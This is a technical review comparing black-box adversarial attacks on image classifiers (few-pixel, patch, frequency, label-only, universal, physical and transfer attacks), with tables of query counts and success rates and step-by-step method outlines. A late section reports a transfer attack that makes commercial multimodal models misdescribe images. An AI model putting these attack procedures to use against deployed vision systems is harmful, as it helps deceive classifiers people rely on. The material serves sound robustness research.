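With estimated gradients, the patch attack has a slightly higher success rate than the few-pixel attack. Gradient steps suit a patch because the attacker can gradually adjust a fixed block of values, whereas choosing scattered pixels requires many abrupt switches. Random search improves both attacks, but it improves the few-pixel attack much more because it handles these switches easily.

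Patches may owe their reputation for efficiency to the methods available in 2020. PatchAttack fooled ResNet-50 with about 1,000 queries per image, while CornerSearch needed hundreds of thousands just to rank the pixels. Patches looked more efficient mainly because nobody had yet published a good search for free pixels that worked on large images.

### Several pieces instead of one square

Newer attacks that split the patch into pieces are cheaper than Patch-RS. Gupta and colleagues ran STROKE and Patch-RS on several models at a nominal 2% of the image, with up to 10,000 queries:

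| Model | STROKE: success, mean queries | Patch-RS: success, mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.4%, 796 | 92.4%, 1,557 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100%, 180 | 96.5%, 1,387 |
| Vision Transformer | 95.2%, 1,131 | 94.3%, 2,915 |
| DeiT-B, another transformer | 99.8%, 592 | 95.6%, 3,607 |

STROKE needed about half as many queries on ResNet-50 and a sixth as many on DeiT-B. Part of this advantage may come from its looser area limit. (Its counts also leave out the initial query on the unaltered image, but one query hardly matters here.)

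Gupta and colleagues compared STROKE only with other patch attacks, so a comparison with free-pixel attacks has to draw on two papers. On ResNet-50, Sparse-RS with 150 free pixels (0.3% of the image) fooled the model every time and took 359 queries on average. STROKE needed 796, with a nominal area nearly seven times as large. On VGG the two needed almost the same number of queries, 171 and 176, though the networks weren't quite the same version.

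Small differences between papers mean little, because the same attack can produce different averages when someone else runs it. IMPACT's published average on ResNet-50 at the 2% setting is 1,044 queries, but Gupta and colleagues measured 839. For Patch-RS on the Vision Transformer, the published average is 1,524, and they measured 2,915, nearly twice as many. The gap on ResNet-50, a factor of a little over two, is therefore suggestive at best, but it does not support the idea that covering a larger area takes fewer queries than changing free pixels.

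On CIFAR-10, STROKE averaged 56 queries against a ResNet-50, while BruSLeAttack averaged 367 against a WideResNet. But STROKE's strokes covered a nominal 5% of the image, or about 51 pixels, and BruSLeAttack could change only ten.

### Time per image

Two attacks with the same query count can take very different amounts of time, because the attacker also has to compute what to try next. Gupta and colleagues timed three attacks on ResNet-50, using the same images and the same GPU:

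| Attack | Mean queries | Seconds per image | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 796 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| Patch-RS | 1,557 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| IMPACT | 839 | 22.53 | 27 |

IMPACT used only 5% more queries than STROKE but took about a hundred times as long, because its evolutionary search over shapes, positions and content needs far more computation between queries than drawing a random rectangle. Testing a model on 10,000 images would take about 37 minutes with STROKE and about two and a half days with IMPACT.

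The ranking would be different for an attacker querying a commercial service. If each reply took a tenth of a second and the attacker sent one query at a time, STROKE would need about 80 seconds, IMPACT just over 100, and Patch-RS more than 150. At $1.50 per thousand queries, the price Guo and colleagues quoted for Google in 2019, the three attacks would cost $1.19, $1.26 and $2.34 per image. IMPACT's slow computation matters much less when each query takes time and costs money.

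STROKE has a further advantage if the service accepts parallel requests. Its 25 candidates for a stroke don't depend on one another's results, so an attacker could send them together and finish in three or four seconds. With Patch-RS, the attacker has to wait for each answer before choosing which patch to change next.

### Why frequency attacks don't fit on the same scale

On ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT succeeded on 97.8% of images with an average of 1,283 queries, and Sparse-RS with 50 pixels succeeded on 94.6% with an average of 1,176. Either attack could come out ahead depending on how large a change each is allowed, because allowing a larger change can lower the query count. With 150 pixels, the Sparse-RS average falls to 359, and SimBA could lower its average by taking larger steps.

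Matching few-pixel and frequency attacks by pixel count is impossible, because a single cosine pattern normally alters the whole image. Matching them by L2 would severely restrict the few-pixel attack. SimBA-DCT's average L2 of 3.06 is enough to change only about three pixels by the full range of every colour, or about twelve pixels on a mid-grey image, where each colour can change by only half its range.

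Changing the limit can affect the cost even when the attack and the model stay the same. Mahmood and Rathbun collected published results for Square Attack and PPBA, the low-frequency attack from *Projection & Probability-driven Black-box Attack*:

| Target and limit | PPBA: success, mean queries | Square Attack: success, mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L2 of 5 | 84.8%, 668 | 99.3%, 616 |
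| ResNet-50, L-infinity of 0.05 | 96.6%, 481 | 100%, 73 |
| Inception v3, L2 of 5 | 65.3%, 1,051 | 92.2%, 1,100 |
| Inception v3, L-infinity of 0.05 | 67.9%, 1,026 | 99.7%, 197 |

Switching from the L2 limit to the L-infinity limit cut Square Attack's average on ResNet-50 from 616 queries to 73. The L-infinity limit is far looser, since changing every colour value by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of about 19. Under the L-infinity limit, whole-image changes therefore seem to need far fewer queries than few-pixel changes, but under the L2 limit they seem to need more than changing 150 pixels does.

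The table also gives some evidence that frequency attacks are not especially efficient. Under the same nominal limits, PPBA succeeded less often than Square Attack in all four rows. Its query averages are harder to interpret. On Inception v3 with the L2 limit, PPBA failed on 34.7% of images. If each failure had used 10,000 queries, the failures alone would have put the average above 3,400, so the PPBA average must leave out failures or come from a smaller budget.

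Mahmood and Rathbun's survey describes each published success rate by three conditions: whether the model had to give a wrong answer, whether the attack had to stay within a query budget, and whether the perturbation had to stay within a size limit. Two rates are comparable only if they use the same conditions and the same values. For example, ZO-ADMM seems to beat Square Attack on Inception v3, but it had no fixed size limit. (The survey gives ZO-ADMM's success rate as 100% in the text and 98% in the table.) The survey lists CornerSearch and PatchAttack as having no size limit either. Mahmood and Rathbun did not rerun any of the attacks, so they could not provide fair comparisons to replace the unfair ones they identified.

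SimBA is still the closest thing to a fair test of frequency perturbations. Switching from single colour values to cosine patterns cut its median number of queries by 38%. But the pixel version makes hundreds of faint changes per image, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that change a few dozen pixels strongly.

### A test that would settle it

A fairly simple experiment for patches would let the attacker change 64 pixels, arranged as 64 single pixels, 16 squares of 2 × 2, four squares of 4 × 4, or one square of 8 × 8. The images, models, colours and rule for accepting changes would stay the same. Any arrangement of larger squares can also be made from smaller ones, so the best available perturbation cannot improve as the squares grow. If larger squares still need fewer queries, the search must be easier. An area of 400 pixels would be less informative, because 150 freely placed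 pixels already fool VGG and ResNet-50 every time.

The budget should vary too. Sparse-RS and Patch-RS adjust their schedules to the number of queries allowed, so a run planned for 10,000 queries takes large steps for longer than a run planned for 200. Each attack needs separate runs at several budgets, with a curve showing the share of images fooled after each number of queries. Testing more than one search method would also be wise, because estimated gradients gave such different results for free pixels and patches.

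Frequency attacks need an extra step to make the limits equivalent. The most sensible rule is probably to match them by visibility. Researchers could run each attack at several limits, show people the resulting images, and find the limit at which participants notice the change in half of them. They could then compare query counts at those limits.

Few-pixel attacks might lose much of their advantage in such a test. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study noticed nearly all of the 50-pixel changes, so the attacker would have to use weaker colours, fewer pixels or both. That could take many more queries. Limiting each colour value to a change of 4/255 made GreedyPixel's average query count on ResNet-50 about 13 times higher. Some of that increase comes from testing pixels one at a time, so a better search for faint, scattered changes could reduce it.

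## Targeted, universal, label-only and physical attacks

Most of the query counts so far are for an easy task, getting a model that reveals its scores to misclassify one image in any way. Testing the claim that few-pixel attacks are inflexible requires harder tasks. Researchers have measured targeted attacks in all three families, but there is very little evidence on physical attacks.

### Choosing the wrong class

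Croce and colleagues ran three targeted attacks on VGG and ResNet-50, with a random target class for each image:

| Change | Query budget | VGG: success, median queries | ResNet-50: success, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 free pixels | 100,000 | 98.2%, 4,914 | 95.6%, 6,960 |
| 40 × 40 patch (1,600 pixels) | 50,000 | 72.7%, 14,407 | 55.6%, 34,775 |
| Frame, 3 pixels wide (2,652 pixels) | 50,000 | 65.7%, 27,590 | 88.0%, 15,325 |

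An untargeted attack with 150 pixels needed a median of 25 queries on VGG and 49 on ResNet-50, so aiming at a particular class takes roughly 140 to 200 times as many queries. The targeted few-pixel attack still succeeds on nearly every image. It uses the same random swaps as the untargeted attack but starts by replacing 5% of its pixels at a time instead of 15%.

The free-pixel attack's larger query budget, twice that of the patch attack, doesn't explain the gap. After 20,000 queries, the free-pixel attack had already reached about 90% success on VGG and 80% on ResNet-50, which is better than the patch attack did with 50,000 queries and more than ten times as many pixels.

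Working patches exist for most of these images. LOAP, which uses the model's gradients, found a 40 × 40 patch that worked for 99.4% of images on VGG and 94.8% on ResNet-50. Patch-RS therefore fails mainly because its search doesn't find working patches, and a better search could narrow the gap.

Earlier few-pixel attacks were much less flexible and rarely reached a chosen target class. PGD₀ with estimated gradients reached it on 0.4% of images on VGG and 1.4% on ResNet-50, even with 100,000 queries. CornerSearch reached it on 3% and 2%, respectively, with 450,000 queries.

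Dividing a patch into pieces helps with targeted attacks too. Gupta and colleagues give these results for a nominal 2% of the image and 10,000 queries:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 43.0% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| IMPACT | 57.8% | 35.4% | 48.2% |
| Patch-RS | 20.0% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| PatchAttack | 15.4% | 16.8% | 13.6% |

As in the untargeted comparison, only STROKE was run, the other rows were copied from the IMPACT paper, and STROKE's area limit applies to the average image. STROKE's lead on VGG-16 and the Vision Transformer is probably still real, because at a nominal 1% it reached the target on 71.8% and 69.6% of images respectively, far above IMPACT's rates at 2%. IMPACT's lead on ResNet-50 is probably real too, since any extra area would have favoured STROKE.

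The best few-pixel attack, BruSLeAttack, outperforms all of these patch attacks. With 500 pixels (1% of the image) and the same 10,000 queries, it made ResNet-50 predict the target class 97.7% of the time and the Vision Transformer 86.8% of the time. The papers used different images and target classes, so the exact gaps mean little, but they are large enough to take seriously.

Frequency attacks can also reach a chosen class. With changes to each colour value limited to 0.03, the low-frequency version of NES from Guo, Frank and Weinberger succeeded on 98.6% of images within 100,000 queries, with a median of about 12,000. This median isn't comparable with the 6,960 queries for 150 free pixels, because it covers only successful runs and the limit is of a different kind. Even among whole-image attacks, the ranking can depend on the size of the change. AutoZOOM, another attack that estimates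 gradients, needed fewer queries on average than low-frequency NES (13,525 against 17,558), but its perturbations were nearly four times as large in L2.

### A superpixel attack with very few queries

A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, such as a patch of sky or part of a dog's ear. Ho, Nguyen and Le, in *SPARC*, a paper from April 2026, describe what they call the first targeted attack based on superpixels. It works roughly like this:

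1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Hide random selections of them, query the model each time, and work out which ones matter most to its prediction.
3. Collect pictures of the target class and subtract the original image from each. These differences, and their opposites, are the candidate directions.
4. Change the most important superpixels along these directions, within limits on the total size of the change. Add new directions if progress stalls.

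The method isn't a patch attack in the usual sense, because it may change many regions slightly instead of replacing one completely. On Inception v3, it reached the target on 65.7% of images with an average of 1,614 queries:

| Targeted attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 65.7% | 1,614 | 0.48 |
| EigenBA | 80.6% | 2,730 | 7.93 |
| SimBA | 74.4% | 5,762 | 8.42 |
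| BABIES-DCT | 99.2% | 9,429 | 12.0 |
| Square Attack | 78.0% | 16,746 | 3.0 |

BABIES-DCT, a frequency attack, succeeds far more often than SPARC, but its perturbation is about 25 times as large, and Ho and colleagues say it leaves visible artefacts. Determining which attack is better would require testing SPARC with a larger perturbation or BABIES-DCT with a smaller one.

The query averages are also doubtful. SPARC could use up to 20,000 queries per image and failed on 34.3% of images. Counting each failure as 20,000 queries would put the average above 6,800. The reported average is lower, so either it leaves out failures or many failed searches stopped early, which the method's other limits allow. In the untargeted part of the comparison, the figures for Square Attack match its published average over successes only.

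The small targeted L2 is also surprising, because targeted attacks are harder and normally need larger changes. SPARC's untargeted perturbations averaged 2.62, more than five times its targeted average. This may be because the targeted average covers only successes, and these were images already close to the target class. Ho and colleagues don't say how they chose the target classes, and a class to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability is much easier to reach than a random one.

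### One patch for many images

A universal perturbation has to work on images that the attacker has never seen. Croce and colleagues made universal patches of 50 × 50 pixels (5% of the image), each meant to turn any picture into one chosen class, using only queries to the target model:

1. Take 30 training images and put the same patch on each at a random position.
2. Change the patch as Patch-RS does, and keep the change if it lowers the total loss over all 30 images.
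3. After 10,000 rounds, replace the images and positions with new ones, so that the patch doesn't become fitted to the old ones.
4. Stop after 100,000 rounds.

They then placed each finished patch at 100 random positions on each of 500 images and counted how often the model predicted the target class. The averages over ten target classes were:

| How the attacker made the patch | VGG | ResNet-50 |
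|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Same scheme, content by Square Attack | 72.9% | 29.6% |
| Gradient estimation (ZO-AdaMM) | 45.8% | 6.0% |
| Gradients of the other network | at most 3.3% | 0.0% |

For the last row, the attacker used ResNet-50 as the surrogate for VGG, and VGG as the surrogate for ResNet-50. When tested on new images against the surrogate, the better method's patches worked 94.9% of the time on ResNet-50 and 99.6% on VGG. The patches therefore generalized to new images but didn't transfer to the other network.

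Making a patch by queries is expensive. Each round sends all 30 images to the model, so 100,000 rounds take three million queries. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per thousand, a single patch would cost about $4,500, though the attacker could then use it on any number of pictures. The results on ResNet-50 also had a standard deviation of eight percentage points between runs.

Universal frames generated by Frame-RS had average success rates of 55.5% on VGG and 65.3% on ResNet-50. A frame always occupies the same pixels, so the attack doesn't have to choose positions to suit each image. But a frame covers far more pixels than a few-pixel attack changes.

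Universal attacks with only a few dozen pixels seem harder to achieve. Vargas and Su found that one-pixel attacks rarely worked after the pixel was moved to a random position in the same image, which suggests that the weak spots depend on what the picture shows. If so, a fixed set of pixels would hit weak spots in some images and miss them in others. This is only a guess based on image-specific attacks, because Croce and colleagues tested universal patches and frames but no universal few-pixel attack.

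Universal perturbations are more promising for frequency patterns. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* is about perturbations of this kind, so they exist, but that doesn't settle how well an attacker could make one using only queries. The random-noise experiment by Guo, Frank and Weinberger is also somewhat encouraging, because they didn't fit their coarse noise to the image. Making a classifier assign any image to a chosen class would be much harder.

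### Restoring pixels when only the label is visible

Sparse-RS keeps a swap if it lowers the margin. An attacker who sees only the top label can't measure the margin, and so can't use this rule to guide the search.

The usual label-only method gradually moves a misclassified image towards the original, which doesn't work directly for few-pixel attacks. Averaging the two images halves the L2 size of the perturbation but leaves the same pixels changed. The L0 count, which is the number of changed pixels, falls only when a pixel returns exactly to its original value.

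Label-only few-pixel attacks therefore start with a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies, then put some of the original pixel values back. They keep the restored values if the label is still wrong. Each query is useful because it shows whether those values can be restored without losing the misclassification.

The Pointwise attack does this greedily. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, devised it to test their own robust classifier of handwritten digits. SparseEvo, a 2022 attack from the BruSLeAttack team, instead evolves a population of masks that record which pixels stay altered.

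Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, argue that the best number of values to restore at once changes during the attack. At first, most of the altered values are unnecessary, so it makes sense to restore hundreds together. Later, nearly every large group contains something the attack needs. Their method works as follows:

1. List the colour values that still differ from the original.
2. Divide them into groups, each normally containing 0.2% of the remaining values. If all 150,528 values of an image differ, that means about 300 per group. When 1,000 are left, it means two.
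3. Restore one group, query the model, and undo the change if the image no longer has a suitable wrong label.
4. After at most 32 such tests, form new groups from what is left and repeat.

A small neural network chooses among seven ways to form the groups. Groups can be half or twice the normal size, and the attack can first try the smallest changes, the largest changes, or the values it has most often restored successfully as part of earlier groups. The network bases its choice on the attack's recent progress and remaining budget, and it keeps learning from one image to the next.

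Zhou and colleagues compared the method with SparseEvo on 200 ImageNet images for each type of attack. An attack counts as successful if the altered share of colour values is below the limit:

| Goal and budget | Limit | ResNet-50: SparseEvo, RLGPA | Vision Transformer: SparseEvo, RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 5,000 queries | 0.1% | 21.5%, 89.0% | 30.0%, 63.0% |
| Untargeted, 5,000 queries | 0.5% | 72.0%, 99.5% | 93.0%, 98.0% |
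| Targeted, 20,000 queries | 0.1% | 0.5%, 3.5% | 0.5%, 3.5% |
| Targeted, 20,000 queries | 0.5% | 29.0%, 75.5% | 15.5%, 73.0% |

At 224 × 224, the 0.1% limit allows 150 colour values, as many as 50 pixels contain. Untargeted attacks seem to lose surprisingly little by seeing only labels. Sparse-RS, which sees the scores, fooled ResNet-50 on 94.6% of images by changing 50 pixels, compared with 89.0% here. (RLGPA's 150 values could be spread over more than 50 pixels, so its limit is somewhat looser.)

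Targeted attacks succeed far less often when only the predicted label is available. With a limit of 150 colour values on ResNet-50, Sparse-RS reached the target on 80.0% of images, while the label-only RLGPA reached it on 3.5%. Sparse-RS had five times as many queries, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Label-only targeted attacks become practical at the looser limit of 0.5%, or about 750 values.

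Pointwise fails at targeted attacks on large images. After 20,000 queries against ResNet-50, its median perturbation still changed 66% of the colour values. A single pass that tests each pixel separately would take 50,176 queries.

SparseEvo sometimes outperforms RLGPA when few queries are allowed. With 2,000 queries and the 0.5% limit, SparseEvo's untargeted attack fooled the Vision Transformer on 74.0% of images, against 51.5% for RLGPA. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries and a 5% limit, the rates were 90% for SparseEvo and 24% for RLGPA.

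The learning may not be essential either. On 100 targeted CIFAR-10 images, the full method left a median of 24.5 altered values. Resetting the network for each image raised this to 122.5, but a fixed rule that always used normal-sized groups and the record of earlier restorations left 25.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without regrouping, the median was 128. An attacker could probably skip the neural network and keep the regrouping and the record.

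Patch and frequency attacks can also work with only the predicted label. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* presents a patch attack of this kind, while the low-frequency Boundary Attack and QEBA-F use coarse patterns. Smooth perturbations have an advantage in the label-only setting because an attacker can shrink them gradually.

### Attacks that have to pass through a camera

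A physical attack has to work despite printing, lighting, camera blur, and changes in distance and angle. When an object appears at half its original width and height, each new pixel averages four old ones. If the attack changed only one of those four, a quarter of the change remains. A 20 × 20 patch shrinks to 10 × 10, but large blocks of a single colour inside it keep that colour.

Faint patterns are hard to use in physical attacks because ordinary differences in lighting or ink can easily be larger than the perturbation. A change of 4/255, for example, is less than 2% of the colour range. A whole-image pattern also covers the background, which the attacker usually can't print on.

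One-pixel attacks are also sensitive to placement. When Vargas and Su moved successful one-pixel changes to an adjacent pixel, about two thirds of them stopped working. The universal patches worked at random positions on VGG most of the time. The comparison favors them because their makers trained them for this, but it shows that a patch can tolerate being misplaced. An image-specific patch from Patch-RS might not tolerate it, because it is fitted to the pixels around it.

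Gupta and colleagues report a small physical test of two attacks that use several pieces. They photographed the attacked images with a phone from 20 cm away, without tilting it, and classified the photographs with ResNet-50:

| Attack | Success on the digital image | Success after photographing |
|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 99% | 46% |
| IMPACT | 85% | 52% |

IMPACT did worse than STROKE on the digital images but better on the photographs. This fits the argument about blur, since STROKE's pieces are only a pixel or two wide, while IMPACT's can be broader. The six-point gap could also be due to chance, and Gupta and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. They report no figure for photographs of the unaltered images, so some of the errors may have come from the camera rather than the attack. The test used a fixed distance and no tilt, so it did not measure the effect of changing the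 view.

The test didn't include single pixels or frequency patterns, so the argument that patches survive better than these is based mostly on optics. The closest evidence for frequency patterns comes from a digital attack by Guo, Frank and Weinberger on a model that first compressed each image as a JPEG or reduced its colours to eight levels per channel. The ordinary Boundary Attack made no progress, but the low-frequency version reduced the average mean squared change to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. Coarse patterns can therefore survive some loss of detail. However, the attacker could adapt to the compression by querying the model through it, whereas someone who prints a pattern usually gets far fewer attempts.

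Several of these papers mention real-world attacks as a motivation without testing any. Guo, Frank and Weinberger mention altered road signs, and Ho and colleagues call their method suitable for real-world black-box use, but both groups attacked only digital images. Croce and colleagues also tested their universal patches only digitally. They placed the patches at random positions, which imitates one way a physical sticker varies, but did not print them.

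## Whether a perturbation works on a model never queried

According to the GreedyPixel paper, the main advantage of frequency attacks is that they transfer well to models the attacker never queried. But some "frequency" attacks restrict the perturbation to certain frequencies, while others only use frequencies to compute it, and the evidence for transfer is quite different for the two kinds.

### Why perturbations transfer, and why they fail to

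Models trained on similar images for the same task learn some of the same patterns, so a perturbation that exploits a shared pattern can fool several of them. Each model also responds to patterns that the others don't.

Suppose a surrogate and a target both have a margin of 0.50 on an image. One unit of a shared pattern lowers both margins by 0.30, while one unit of another pattern lowers the surrogate's margin by 0.60 and leaves the target's unchanged. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient will favour the second pattern because it is twice as effective on the surrogate. One unit of it brings the surrogate's margin to −0.10, but the target's stays at 0.50. Two units of the shared pattern would have brought both margins to −0.10, making both models misclassify the image.

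Sharma and colleagues therefore describe transfer as a problem of generalisation, and an attack can overfit its surrogate much as a model can overfit its training data. The clearest evidence comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, who retested dozens of transfer attacks under common settings. (This is a different group from the one behind GreedyPixel.) Most of the attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet images and an L-infinity limit of 16/255. The last column below averages the results on seven undefended models that the attacks never used, three convolutional networks and four transformers:

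| Attack | Steps along the surrogate's gradient | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision Transformer | Seven unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One large step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | Ten small steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |

Taking ten small steps instead of one large one doubles the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on the other models, because small steps follow the surrogate's gradient more closely, including the parts other models don't share. Momentum adds a running total of earlier gradients to each step. This gives more weight to directions that keep recurring and restores the success rate on the other models.

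Attacking several surrogates at once also improves transfer. Using four convolutional surrogates instead of ResNet-50 alone raised the average success rate on the four transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. A pattern that affects only one surrogate presumably has less influence on the combined gradient.

Many of the stronger recent attacks look for a perturbation whose neighbours also fool the surrogate. If the target's loss is roughly a shifted copy of the surrogate's, a perturbation in the middle of a broad plateau may still work on the target, but one on a narrow peak will probably miss. MEF, which uses this approach, reached 86.7% on the seven unseen models.

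### The 2019 test of low frequencies

Low-frequency perturbations might transfer better because models share more weaknesses to coarse patterns. But any restriction on the perturbation also leaves less room for overfitting, so a benefit might have nothing to do with low frequencies as such. Sharma and colleagues designed their 2019 study to separate these explanations. They ran MI-FGSM with a mask on the perturbation's DCT coefficients:

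**masked perturbation = inverse DCT (mask × DCT (perturbation))**

The mask is 1 for the coefficients the attacker may use and 0 for the rest. The attack applied it both during the search and to the finished perturbation, so it could optimise within the permitted frequencies. Four kinds of mask kept the lowest, middle, highest or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of coefficients in each. For example, keeping 128 frequencies along each axis of a 299 × 299 image leaves 18.3% of the coefficients.

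The main transfer test paired four sources with five targets, making 20 pairs. The sources were single networks or groups of three, either ordinary or trained on attacked images (adversarial training). All five targets had defences: one was an adversarially trained network, and the other four each put a different filter in front of that network. The filters came from the best entries in a 2017 defence competition. They removed noise with a trained network, randomly resized and padded the image, shifted and rotated it, or smoothed it. A separate test used an undefended target, NASNet.

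In untargeted attacks on the defended models, perturbations made with the low-frequency DCT mask transferred much better than those made without a mask. They also transferred better than those made with the other three masks, so the benefit came from the coarse patterns rather than from searching fewer coefficients. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and then enlarging it, had much the same effect as the low-frequency mask.

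However, the benefit depended on the defence. Low frequencies did not improve transfer from ordinary models to NASNet. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences of the time mostly protected against fine patterns and left models almost as vulnerable to coarse ones as undefended models were. Their results do not show that coarse perturbations transfer better in general.

Restricting targeted attacks to low frequencies did not make them succeed against the defended models either, even with a perturbation limit of 32/255, twice the limit for untargeted attacks.

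On CIFAR-10, restricting perturbations to low frequencies made them transfer less well. Attacks transferred from one adversarially trained model to another succeeded 38.1% of the time with all 32 frequencies per axis, 28.8% with the lowest 16, and 20.0% with the lowest four. With an ordinary model as the source, the rate was about 14% in every setting, barely above the 12.9% of images the target misclassified before any attack. Such small images apparently don't have a wide enough range of frequencies for the restriction to help.

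The 2026 benchmark includes a test that comes close to repeating the ImageNet experiment. One of its attacks, TIM, blurs the surrogate's gradient before each step, which removes fine detail. TIM averaged 31.1% on the seven undefended models, slightly below the 34.3% of plain MI-FGSM, but 37.7% on the five defences, where MI-FGSM averaged 31.5%. This fits the 2019 finding, although blurring the gradient restricts the perturbation less than masking it directly.

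The attacker pays for the better transfer to defended models in visibility, because Sharma and colleagues could see these perturbations at 16/255.

### Spectrum simulation

Spectrum simulation, which Long and colleagues published in 2022, is probably the main reason to associate frequencies with good transfer between ordinary models. It changes the image's frequencies at random while computing the gradient:

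1. Apply the DCT to the current image.
2. Multiply each coefficient by its own random factor near 1. The method also adds some random noise.
3. Transform the result back into an image, and compute the surrogate's gradient for it.
4. Repeat with new random factors and average the gradients.
5. Use the average to take one step, and start again from the new image.

The four-pixel image used earlier to explain the DCT has coefficients of 1.0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying them by 1.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4 gives 1.10, 0.24, 0.36 and 0.14, which changes the pixels from 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.92, 0.54, 0.42 and 0.32. A person would still recognise a picture changed in this way, but the surrogate responds to it a little differently. Averaging over many such versions should favour directions that don't depend on the surrogate's exact response to one image. This is a bit like attacking several surrogates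 at once.

Spectrum simulation does not restrict the perturbation to a frequency band. The attacker discards the altered images after computing their gradients, and the finished perturbation can contain any mixture of coarse and fine patterns. The method's success is therefore evidence that varying the input helps, but it is little evidence about whether low-frequency perturbations transfer.

Attacks that vary the input in other ways do at least as well. These are their average success rates on the same seven unseen models in the 2026 benchmark:

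| Attack | What it does to the image before computing gradients | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 34.3% |
| Spectrum simulation | Rescales its frequencies at random | 75.6% |
| DEM | Resizes it by several factors | 76.4% |
| DeCoWA | Warps it elastically | 81.8% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 84.5% |

Spectrum simulation more than doubles MI-FGSM's success rate, but so does resizing the image. The small differences between these methods may not be meaningful, because the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients computed per step.

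The same benchmark includes FAP, a trained generator that does concentrate the perturbation on frequencies that seem important to many models. It averaged 40.8%. The other attacks in the table don't train a generator, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result doesn't suggest that choosing frequencies matters as much as varying the input.

### Filtering the gradient

An attacker can also remove high frequencies from the gradient without banning them from the perturbation. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, did this in an attack on multimodal models, which take both images and text. They multiply each DCT coefficient of the gradient by

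**(1 − d)^1.5**

where *d* is 0 for the flat pattern and 1 for the finest one. A pattern halfway along this scale keeps about 35% of its strength. The attack then moves every colour value according to the sign of the accumulated gradient, which can put fine detail back into the perturbation.

The attack tries to make a model describe one picture as if it were another, and a language model judges whether the two descriptions match. Its success rates therefore aren't comparable with those for classifiers, but removing the filter shows how much it contributes:

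| Target | Full attack | Without the gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 53.1% |

The filter helped on two models and slightly hurt on the third, though that last difference could be due to chance. A gradual filter also worked better than one with a sharp cut-off, which suggests that the finer parts of the gradient still contain useful information.

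The same attack, however, compares the two pictures using the high-frequency part of the surrogates' internal features, because Yuan and colleagues argue that the low-frequency part mostly repeats information about the whole scene. These frequencies describe how features vary from one image tile to the next, not how colours vary between pixels. It can therefore be true of one attack both that high frequencies transfer and that low frequencies transfer.

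### Waves with a location

*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for frequency perturbations. Its attack describes the perturbation with a Gabor frame, a set of patterns that each combine a wave with a smooth window at a particular position, whereas a cosine pattern covers the whole image. The set is overcomplete, meaning it has more patterns than it needs to build any image. With the paper's ImageNet settings, there are 448 patterns for the 224 pixels along each axis.

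The attack limits the perturbation *δ* by

**δᵀMδ ≤ ε²**

where the matrix *M* depends on the frame and determines how much each direction counts towards the limit. If *M* were the identity matrix, this would be an ordinary L2 limit. Here, the permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid, which reaches further in some directions than in others. At each step, the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient, adjusted for this shape, and pulls the perturbation back inside the ellipsoid if it has gone too far.

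They compared the attack with AutoAttack and with F-PGD, a gradient attack that uses Fourier frequencies. The table gives average success rates on models other than the one each attack used:

| Models | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | F-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, defended | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |

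AutoAttack and F-PGD had an L-infinity limit of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. The Gabor attack had no L-infinity limit. Kouni and colleagues instead chose its ε so that its set of permitted perturbations had the same volume as those of the other attacks.

Two sets of perturbations can have the same volume even if one allows much stronger perturbations than the other. In two dimensions, a square with sides of 2 has an area of 4, as does an ellipse that extends 10 units from its centre in one direction and about 0.13 in the other. An attacker can move at most 1.4 units from the centre of the square but 10 from the centre of the ellipse. Whether the Gabor attack benefits from this depends on how stretched its ellipsoid is. Doubling ε on ImageNet raised the Gabor attack's success on ordinary models only from 74.5% to 75.4%, while AutoAttack's rose from 33.6% to 44.0%. This hints that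 the Gabor attack does benefit, since its perturbations may already have been strong enough at the lower setting for extra strength to matter little.

The evidence on visibility is limited to SSIM scores for sample images. The Gabor attack scored higher than both baselines, though only slightly on ordinary models. A comparison at the same L-infinity size, or a test with participants, would be more convincing.

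The choice of competitors also favors the new attack. AutoAttack is designed to break the model it has access to, and the benchmark's I-FGSM results show how badly such attacks can transfer. Spectrum simulation or BSR would have been a harder test. The comparison also lacked a version with an ordinary L2 limit, which might have shown whether the Gabor patterns matter or whether dropping the L-infinity limit is enough.

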